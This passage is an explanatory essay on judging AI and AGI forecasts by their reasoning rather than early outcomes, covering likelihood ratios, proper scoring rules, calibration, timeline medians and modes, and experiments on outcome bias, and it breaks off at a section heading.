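# Judging AI safety forecasts by reasoning quality rather than early outcomes

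## What does it mean to judge a forecast by its reasoning?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are about when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much damage they might then do. Governments, companies and researchers use them to decide how urgently to prepare. Many are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against its arrival, but people still grade such forecasts, mostly by what has happened so far.

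Process-based scoring means grading the evidence, methods and logic behind a forecast, regardless of whether it came true. The choice between this and scoring by outcome matters most when forecasters state probabilities, because a 30% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening.

### A 30% forecast of something that happens

Just before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% or 28% chance of winning, depending on the version of its model. Most rival forecasts were much lower. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists PredictWise at 11% and the Huffington Post at 1.7%, while Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton 99%. Trump won, and the next day a columnist wrote in an update to Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) that he had made a mockery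 of all the modelers, allowing only out of charity that the result was compatible with Silver's model.

A forecast that gives an event a 29% chance isn't shown to be wrong when the event happens, since a 29% chance is slightly more likely than two heads in a row from a fair coin. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. People also misread 50% forecasts as giving up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that nobody accuses the National Weather Service of this when it announces a 50% chance of rain.

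One event can still favor one forecast over another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the event's probability under one forecast by its probability under the other. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning in 2016 and the Huffington Post gave him 1.7%, so his win strongly favored FiveThirtyEight, by about 17 to one. PollSavvy, a high school junior and his statistics teacher, gave him 18%, so his win favored FiveThirtyEight over PollSavvy by only 1.6 to one.

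Trump's win also doesn't show that FiveThirtyEight read the polls better. The polling blog Votamatic explains that FiveThirtyEight's model put less trust in the polls, which widened the range of outcomes in both directions and pulled Clinton's chance back toward 50%. The model didn't interpret the data as more favorable to Trump. Silver deserves credit for arguing before the vote that the state polls might all miss in the same direction. Wang later admitted that he had underestimated this correlated error by a factor of five. A careful reader could have found that flaw before election day. Counting correct calls would have hidden it, because Wang got more states right than any other forecaster BuzzFeed News graded.

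Silver's early forecasts for the Republican primaries would have been open to criticism for their reasoning even if Trump had lost. Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2% in August 2015 and at 12 to 13% by early January. In the list of lessons that Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces, he says that a probabilistic forecast is hard to judge from one event, but also that no statistical model lay behind those early odds, which "may have been most of the problem".

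AI forecasts take the same form. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raises his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If it happens, the outcome will favor the new estimate over the old by about two to one, but if it doesn't, the outcome will favor the old estimate only slightly, by about 85 to 70.

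### Scores, calibration and resolution

Forecasters who answer many questions can add up their scores. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the 30% forecast scores ln 0.30 = −1.20 and the 1% forecast scores ln 0.01 = −4.61. Higher is better, and the gap between the two forecasts is wider than with the Brier score. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so BuzzFeed News counted every 0% as 0.01%, to allow for rounding.

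Published scores need careful reading because conventions vary. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* sums the Brier terms over every possible answer and reverses the sign, so a score of 0.49 becomes −0.98. Among large forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Both are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. Stating 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better, while stating 10% or 50% gives 0.25. A rule that uses the absolute difference between the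 forecast and the outcome is not proper. Under that rule, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.42 and stating 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating.

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen. Checking this takes many events, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 30% to each of ten independent events will see fewer than two or more than four of them happen about three times in ten. Calibration is also not enough, since a forecaster can achieve it by always repeating the historical average, which tells nobody anything new. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be as sharp (concentrated) as calibration allows. They add that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of questions. For example, even the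 best election forecasts of 2016 had worse Brier scores than any prominent forecast of 2012, a year with far fewer surprises.

All of this depends on a question's resolution, which is both the moment when someone can settle it under its stated rules and the answer it then gets. Writing those rules is hard. Even professionally curated questions are often annulled or disputed, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). In early 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky noticed that the official challenge required the developers to release the system's code before the contest, so the answer could have been no even if an AI was able to win gold.

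### Timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when an AI milestone will arrive. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

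The median year is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The modal year is the single most likely year of arrival. They can lie well apart, as in this invented forecast from the start of 2026:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Total by end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 86% |
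| Later or never | 14% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027 and the median is 2030. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 76% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year. Forecasts often have this shape because progress can be only so early but almost indefinitely late. The AI Futures Project adds that it projects slower growth in computing power and human research labor in later years, which lengthens the right-hand tail.

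Confusing a forecast's modal year with its median year can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, four newspapers compared the modal year behind its scenario *AI 2027* with figures that a newer model gave for median settings. Part of the delay they reported was only the difference between a mode and a median.

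### Sound reasoning, good results and the other combinations

Poker players have a word, "resulting", for judging a decision by how it turned out. Psychologists speak of outcome bias. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians, compares it to scoring last week's forecast against a curve that someone has fitted with this week's data. The column crosses the quality of a decision with the quality of its result and names each of the four cells. Forecasts fit the same table, here with an example from AI in each cell:

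| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | "Deserved win": extending the trend in AI task length | "Bad beat": the Dartmouth proposal |
| **Unsound or weak reasoning** | "Dumb luck": Dreyfus's early criticism of AI | "Just deserts": Lucas's argument from Gödel |

The trend comes from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. In March 2025, METR reported that this "time horizon" had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extended the trend had six years of measurements to support the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recount that in December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, above the trend. The extrapolation was right about the direction but too cautious about the speed, so even this "good result" depends on how strictly one judges the forecast.

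The other examples come from Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, expected a carefully chosen group to make significant advances in one summer. They were wildly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues judge that their forecast would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, attacked its optimism in the 1960s and turned out to be prescient. But Armstrong and colleagues class his criticism as based on philosophical argument, non-expert judgment and analogy with other cases.

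J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the system cannot prove that sentence. Armstrong and colleagues find that this argument implicitly assumes a real program on a real machine is more like a logically perfect reasoner than like a person. They also draw from it the testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. AI has since advanced a great deal without self-reference impeding it.

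"Dumb luck" is a harsh and perhaps inaccurate description of Dreyfus's success. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than his, but the opposite was true. This could be chance, or the measures may have been bad and Dreyfus's reasoning better than its pedigree suggested. Two cases are too few to tell which, but the second possibility is a real objection to grading forecasts by process alone, and nobody could have raised it without looking at outcomes.

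### Three kinds of early evidence

Before a long-range forecast resolves, people point to three different things as evidence about it.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching a gold-medal score by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Because both forecasters had stated probabilities beforehand, we can calculate that the result favored Yudkowsky by at least two to one on that question. The result doesn't settle how much of that credit should extend to their views on AI risk. The same problem arises with larger sets of questions, such as the 2025 survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covers short-run questions and helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'".

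Suppose 2027 ends without the milestone in the table above. The forecaster had given this outcome a 76% chance, so it would be largely expected. It would count heavily only against someone who had thought the milestone would probably happen before 2028.

An **early indicator** is a near-term result, such as a benchmark score, that people use as evidence about a forecast that resolves later. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizon for coding tasks to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. An indicator needs a theory that connects it to the later event, and the theory may be wrong. The Olympiad medal, for example, settles a bet about medals but is a much less clear sign of general ability. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that even a gold for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system,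 might reveal nothing new if the problems happened to be solvable by brute force.

### Why AI safety forecasts are hard to grade

Judging long-term forecasts by their outcomes requires a long wait. When *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) asked forecasters to rate research questions, seven of nine rated the effectiveness of long-term forecasting 4 or higher for importance, but the group rated it the least feasible question of all. Most older long-range forecasts were also too vague to grade rigorously. AGI is a one-time event, so even its arrival will give only one data point per forecaster. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on short-term track records instead, because someone well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated on AGI. Forecasts of human extinction can never be confirmed by their outcomes, because nobody would be left to record them.

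Forecasts also use terms so loose that either side of a dispute can claim a win or deny a loss. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between answers from the same experts. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since one is forecasting what a laboratory can build and the other what an economy will absorb.

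Many of these forecasts also depend on what governments and companies do. Some state the condition, such as a forecast that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. If the condition is never met, the forecast never resolves. Others leave the condition unstated. Forecasters can also influence the outcomes they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law of chip progress became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. A warning can instead make the predicted outcome less likely. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of an AI disaster under current policy and a government then tightens the policy, a decade without disaster is poor evidence that the 30% was too high.

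## How strongly do known outcomes distort judgments of quality?

People think worse of a decision once they learn that it ended badly. This can be reasonable, because a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked a danger. To show that people overreact to outcomes, an experimenter must tell them everything relevant that the decision-maker knew and vary only the result. Any difference in how they rate the decision is then outcome bias. Baron and Hershey named the effect in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) and demonstrated it in five experiments.

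### Surgery, roulette and cards

In Baron and Hershey's main story, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Baron and Hershey chose 8% after pilot tests to make the decision seem difficult. The man's physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. In further versions, the patient makes the decision or has a liver ailment instead of a heart condition.

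Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read matched pairs of stories in which the same decision turned out well or badly, and rated the thinking behind each decision from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite choice inexcusable, a 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would also be reasonable, and a 0 meant both choices were equally good. A physician's decision to operate on a man's heart averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs, the successful version averaged 0.70 higher, about 12% of the length of the scale.

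Each student saw both versions of every story, spaced well apart, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The students rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, favored the successful one in 44% and the unsuccessful one in 9%.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven showed the bias anyway, as did each of the four students who said they had ignored the outcome. Eight students is a very small sample, but a later experiment with 29 participants also found the bias. Its instructions stated that the physician knew nothing the participants didn't and would not perform the operation, and Baron and Hershey discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. A smaller bias remained, about 5% of the scale. Participants also predicted that the physician would be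 slightly more competent in future if the patient had done well.

With gambles, there is less doubt about what the decision-maker might have known. Forty people rated choices whose results depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one story, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. Participants also rated taking the certain $200 lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1).

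The last experiment set good outcomes against good reasoning. Students in a decision-making class imagined a partner drawing cards from two decks, with a red card winning the student and the partner $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of colors. In one version, the partner drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. The partner who lost the first draw was therefore the better decision-maker. But when the partner won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. When the partner lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group didn't change their minds.

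Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. For example, if a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems like a stronger reason not to operate. To test this, they asked people to rate how important each argument was. The ratings shifted as expected for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests, so attention explains at most part of the distortion.

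### Larger repeats of the surgery experiment

Later researchers have tested the heart story on many more people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plan in advance and recruited 692 participants online. Each participant saw only one version, just as people usually see only one outcome in real life, and had to state the 8% risk correctly before rating the decision. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the story in a survey of 2,058 Americans and repeated it about four weeks later.

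| Study and decision-maker | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician, repeat | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

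In the study by Toubia and colleagues, the stated risk of death was 8% in the version where the patient lived and 2% in the version where he died, so participants gave the higher rating to the riskier decision. If the lower risk raised ratings at all, the gap of 0.78 understates the effect of the outcome, but the design can't show by how much. The repeat gave participants the same version they had seen before, so it shows that the effect persists in the same people but isn't an independent replication.

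Aiyer and colleagues ran the cleaner test and found a larger effect than the original study. But unlike the 1988 students, most of their participants thought that outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was above 4. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision at 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had already given.

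Some participants may also have had a fair reason to consider the outcome. In the heart story, the physician may have known more than the 8% figure, and participants might expect a physician to notice if the patient was unusually frail. The gap was indeed wider for physicians than for patients. The roulette gambles, where nobody could have known more, are therefore better evidence of pure bias than the largest numbers in the table.

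### How experiments separate outcome bias from hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is a mistake about how predictable an event was, whereas outcome bias is a mistake about how good a decision was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. According to Baron and Hershey, he gave people a scenario, told them how it had ended and asked them to guess what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes another common procedure, in which the same people estimate the probabilities before and after they learn what happened.

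Experiments on outcome bias tell participants the probability of the outcome to keep hindsight bias from affecting the results. Someone who hears that the heart patient died shows hindsight bias if she concludes that the operation must have been riskier than the stated 8%, and outcome bias if she accepts the 8% but still thinks less of the physician. The two biases can add up in ordinary life. They can also mix in the laboratory if participants don't believe the stated probability, although the odds of a fair roulette wheel are harder to doubt.

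This method doesn't carry over easily to real forecasts, because nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event such as an election. A reader who gave a low rating to FiveThirtyEight's 29% for Donald Trump after the 2016 election might have believed that anyone could have seen his victory coming, which would be hindsight bias. Or she might have accepted that 29% was sensible the day before and blamed the forecasters anyway. Her rating alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. Asking her what probability would have been reasonable before the vote would help, though hindsight might also distort her answer.

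### When judging costs money

People answering a questionnaire might be more careless than they would be with money at stake. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with a game at two American universities. One player, the principal, wins $6 if a die lands on one of her winning numbers. She starts with one number, and a second player, the agent, can spend his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal sees exactly how many he bought, so the roll gives her no further information about his effort. She can then fine him up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine.

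Principals nevertheless fined agents an average of about $1.50 after a loss and about $0.50 after a win. For the same purchases, they punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When Brownback and Kuhn hid the roll until after the principal had set the fine, fines depended twice as strongly on the agent's effort.

A losing principal might punish bad luck out of disappointment or to even out the winnings. To test these explanations, Brownback and Kuhn recruited outsiders online who gained nothing from the roll and had less money than either player. These outsiders had to pay for the fines they imposed, and they punished bad luck just as heavily as the principals did.

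Another group of outsiders saw a single round and guessed how much the agent had invested on average over all his rounds, with a $1 prize for a close guess. Bad luck on a die roll lowered their guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in effort would have, so the roll affected their judgment of the agent's character. If readers treat forecasters the same way, one lucky forecast will improve their opinion of a forecaster's unrelated forecasts.

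*Good decision vs. good results* (2021) reports a similar pattern in finance. In its three experiments, agents made risky investments for someone else, and the random result strongly affected how that person rated and paid them. Brownback and Kuhn, however, cite a 2003 experiment in which only intentions mattered and a 2013 one in which outcomes had less influence as acting on them became more expensive.

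### Coaches and footballers

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied when professional basketball coaches in the NBA, who judge performance for a living, change their strategy. A one-point loss is almost the same evidence about a team as a one-point win. Price writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that teams with either result won nearly the same share of the five games before it and the five games after it. Yet across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

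A coach might change the line-up after a loss to protect his job, since losing could bring pressure from the owners. The economists therefore also looked at the opposing team's free throws, the unguarded shots that players take after a foul. A coach has almost no control over whether opponents make these shots, and their success had almost no correlation with the margin of victory that betting markets forecast. If opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters in the next game. This effect is small, but it is harder to explain as a sensible response to information. According to BYU News, the economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

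Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied outcomes that were even closer to random. They collected football shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, and compared scoring and non-scoring shots taken from spots within 45 centimeters of each other. As they explain in The Conversation, the players showed no visible difference in skill or performance. Those who scored still got much higher match ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match.

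The higher match ratings alone wouldn't prove much, because a rating partly records what happened and a goal does help the team. Playing time is better evidence because it is a decision about the future, and the scorers didn't go on to play better. University of Technology Sydney (2019) also reports that a lucky goal helped a player most when it was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming rather than established. The larger effect for up-and-coming players makes some sense, since a coach has less other evidence about them, but a shot that goes in off the post should still count for little.

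### Forecasters and language models

There is little direct evidence about how people rate probability forecasters. Most of the experiments described here concern people who make decisions, such as physicians and gamblers. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant because it measured trust in a source of advice. Seventy-five people looked at pictures and later chose which of two images they had seen. On each of 40 trials, they made an initial choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. After learning whether their final choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid.

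In one experiment, participants lost more trust in a decision aid after a wrong recommendation if they ended up with the wrong answer than if they got it right anyway. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, and only the consequences differed. But it gave its recommendations without probabilities, so the experiment can't show how people would treat an adviser who gave a 70% chance to something that didn't happen.

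The reaction to the 2016 election suggests that people punish forecasters when the outcome they considered more likely doesn't happen. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* attributes the anger at forecasters who had given Hillary Clinton the better odds to outcome bias. This is a commentator's interpretation, not an experimental finding. It also leaves out that some critics may have made the simpler mistake of reading any probability above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen.

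Someone who reads a forecast above 50% as a yes and one below 50% as a no will mark a 71% forecast and a 99% forecast as equally wrong if the event doesn't happen, and will give opposite marks to forecasts of 49% and 51%. If a forecaster gives 71% to each of 100 events and 71 of them happen, she will count 29 errors, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Unlike outcome bias, this mistake can occur before anyone knows the result, and asking people what a 71% forecast means should be enough to detect it.

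Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of their survey participants by giving the language model GPT-4.1-mini each person's earlier answers and instructing it to respond as that person. The twins all approved of the physician's decision to operate, and their answers did not differ significantly between the version where the patient lived and the version where he died.

These results don't establish that language models are impartial judges. The twins seemed to favor medicine in general, since only 4% refused a hypothetical vaccine that about 45% of the human participants turned down. A model that approves of every operation has little room to show outcome bias. The lower stated risk in the version where the patient died could also have masked a small effect. And the model was asked to imitate particular people, which it failed to do here, rather than to grade a decision on its merits.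 A better test would give a model the same forecast and reasoning with opposite outcomes and compare the grades.

### What reduces the bias

Hiding the outcome reduced the distortion most. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, principals who had to set the fine before they saw the roll couldn't punish agents for bad luck, and they focused more on effort. But when principals could choose whether to see the roll first, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look, even though they already knew exactly what the agent had done.

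In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, agents understood outcome bias better than the principals who fined them. When agents could choose whether the principal saw the roll before setting the fine, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal good luck. Choosing what to reveal reduced their fines. Outside judges were as biased as the principals.

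Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count also seems not to be enough, because participants in the 1988 and 2023 studies who said so still showed the bias. This is only indirect evidence about warnings, since nobody had warned those participants before they gave their ratings. Many participants in Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment said they hadn't thought about the role of outcomes until the questions at the end, so an earlier prompt might have helped. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a failed decision from the point of view of the person who made it.

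Some evidence supports that advice. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias in 2016 by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for an evaluation. Comparison may help too. Brownback and Kuhn describe a 1995 experiment in which outcomes had less influence on how people repaid others when they could compare one person's intentions with another's.

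The surgery studies weakly suggest the same thing. The gap in ratings of the physician's heart decision was 0.90 among students who rated both versions and 1.36 among people who saw only one. But the two groups were different people in different settings, and the students saw the two versions far apart rather than side by side. The students could also easily repeat their earlier rating, which would make them more consistent but not necessarily better judges.

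People grading a long-range forecast can write down a grade for its reasoning before it resolves, which lets them use the remedy that worked best. Once they know the result, they have to rely on the weaker remedies.

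## When are outcomes fair evidence about reasoning?

Hiding the outcome prevents outcome bias, but it can also remove useful evidence. Unlike the participants in the surgery and roulette experiments, readers of a forecast rarely know everything relevant that the forecaster knew. They see a probability and perhaps a few pages of argument, and have to guess the rest.

Hershey and Baron, the psychologists who named outcome bias, asked in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) when it is justified to judge reasoning by its outcome, and criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of that fallacy is arguing that rain makes the street wet, so a wet street proves that it rained. In the probabilistic version, bad reasoning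 tends to produce bad results, so a bad result is a sign of bad reasoning.

A bad result can be evidence of bad reasoning, though it doesn't prove it. Hedden points out in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that if A makes B more likely, B also makes A more likely. So if bad reasoning makes a bad result more likely, a bad result raises the probability that the reasoning was bad. The increase may be small, and the reasoning may still be more likely good than bad.

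### What a result can reveal

Baron and Hershey described when outcomes are informative in their 1988 paper. They use the term "Actor Information" for what the decision-maker knew and the judge doesn't. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident can reasonably start from the hypothesis that people made bad decisions. Outcomes are most useful when the decision-maker knew much more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

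AI forecasts often rely on information that readers can't see. Suppose an employee of an AI company predicts that a model will pass a difficult test within a year, but can't say why. If a model passes, it becomes more likely that the employee had seen strong unpublished results. The same success would reveal less about a forecaster who had published all the evidence and every step of the argument.

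Hedden argues that outcomes can be informative even when people have all the evidence, because they can still be unsure what it supports. In one of his examples, you analyze data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If you think the two are equally likely and then learn that an exposed person did get cancer, the odds become 999 to one in favor of the first. Similarly, results can help forecasters choose between two methods of extrapolating a trend when neither is obviously better.

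One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supports, so the result couldn't teach them anything about that. Hedden replies that even a flawless reasoner should allow that they might have made a mistake. He also accepts that people can overreact to results or be swayed by irrelevant motives, such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument doesn't excuse the participants who criticized a sensible bet on a fair roulette wheel, because nobody had hidden information and the odds were easy to understand.

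### Weighing a single result

Bayes's rule gives the size of the correct reaction. For a forecaster who may or may not be skilled, it is:

odds of skill after the result = prior odds of skill × (probability of the result if skilled ÷ probability of the result if unskilled)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the result is irrelevant.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, applies this rule to courts, which often judge decisions after they have gone wrong. In one case, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and the driver turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the appeals court held this fact irrelevant because the officer couldn't have known it. Dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

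The essay uses an example of 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Good decisions lead to good outcomes 75% of the time, and bad decisions lead to bad outcomes 75% of the time. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 come from bad decisions, so learning of a bad outcome should raise the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%. But this result depends heavily on the share of decisions that are bad to begin with. If only 10% were bad, the odds that a given decision was bad would start at one to nine. A bad outcome is three times as likely after a bad decision as after a good one, so it would raise those odds to one to three, and the decision would still have a 75% chance of having been good.

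The essay also discusses a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. If no meteorologist could have foreseen what kept the day dry, the outcome is not evidence about the forecaster's skill. Usually, though, observers don't know why it stayed dry, and then the outcome is some evidence that the forecaster is poor. For example, if it stays dry after 20% of a good forecaster's 80% forecasts and after 40% of a poor one's, a single dry day doubles the odds that the forecaster is poor.

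### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same series of independent questions. One gives every event an 80% chance and the other gives each 60%. The first is calibrated, so 80% of the events happen.

If the first forecaster gives each event an 80% chance and the rival gives it 60%, an event that happens favors the first forecaster by only four to three, while one that doesn't happen favors the rival by two to one. It therefore takes more than two events that happen to offset one that doesn't.

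To combine independent questions, we multiply their likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding the logarithms of those ratios. The first forecaster's expected gain per question, in natural-log units, is:

0.8 × ln(4/3) + 0.2 × ln(1/2) = 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09

This is also the expected difference between the two forecasters' log scores. The natural log of 20 is about 3.00, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to one takes about 33 questions on average (3.00 ÷ 0.0915).

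Luck still matters a lot after 33 questions. The evidence will have reached 20 to one in only about half of such contests, and the rival will have the better log score in about 11%. Whether 20 to one is enough also depends on the prior odds. A reader who initially thought the rival was four times as likely to be the calibrated one would end up favoring the first forecaster by only five to one.

The number of questions rises steeply as the two forecasts get closer together:

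| Rival's forecast | Expected gain per question for the calibrated 80% forecaster | Questions to reach 20 to one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.832 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.335 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.092 | 33 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 117 |
| 75% | 0.007 | 428 |

A cleverer scoring method can't avoid this problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why with a classic theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts gives the true probabilities, no test is better at detecting which one than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-alarm rate.

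Both forecasters may be wrong. If the events happened about 71% of the time, the likelihood ratio would not consistently favor either the 80% forecaster or the 60% forecaster in the long run. The ratio only compares two forecasts with each other, so a forecaster can beat a rival convincingly and still be badly calibrated.

### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 33 assumes the questions are independent. But ten questions about whether AI systems will reach certain benchmark scores by December might all depend on whether one company releases its next model in time. If all ten events happen and we treat them as independent, they favor the 80% forecaster over the 60% forecaster by (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18 to one. If the events could only happen or fail together, they count as one event, and the ratio is only four to three.

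Most related questions fall somewhere between these extremes. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for a simplified case in which a forecaster calls N state results in each of T elections. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance of a single call and ρ is the correlation between any two calls in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. The formula implies that N correlated calls are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 states are worth fewer than five independent calls, and even a million counties would be worth no more than five.

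### Why election forecasters are hard to tell apart

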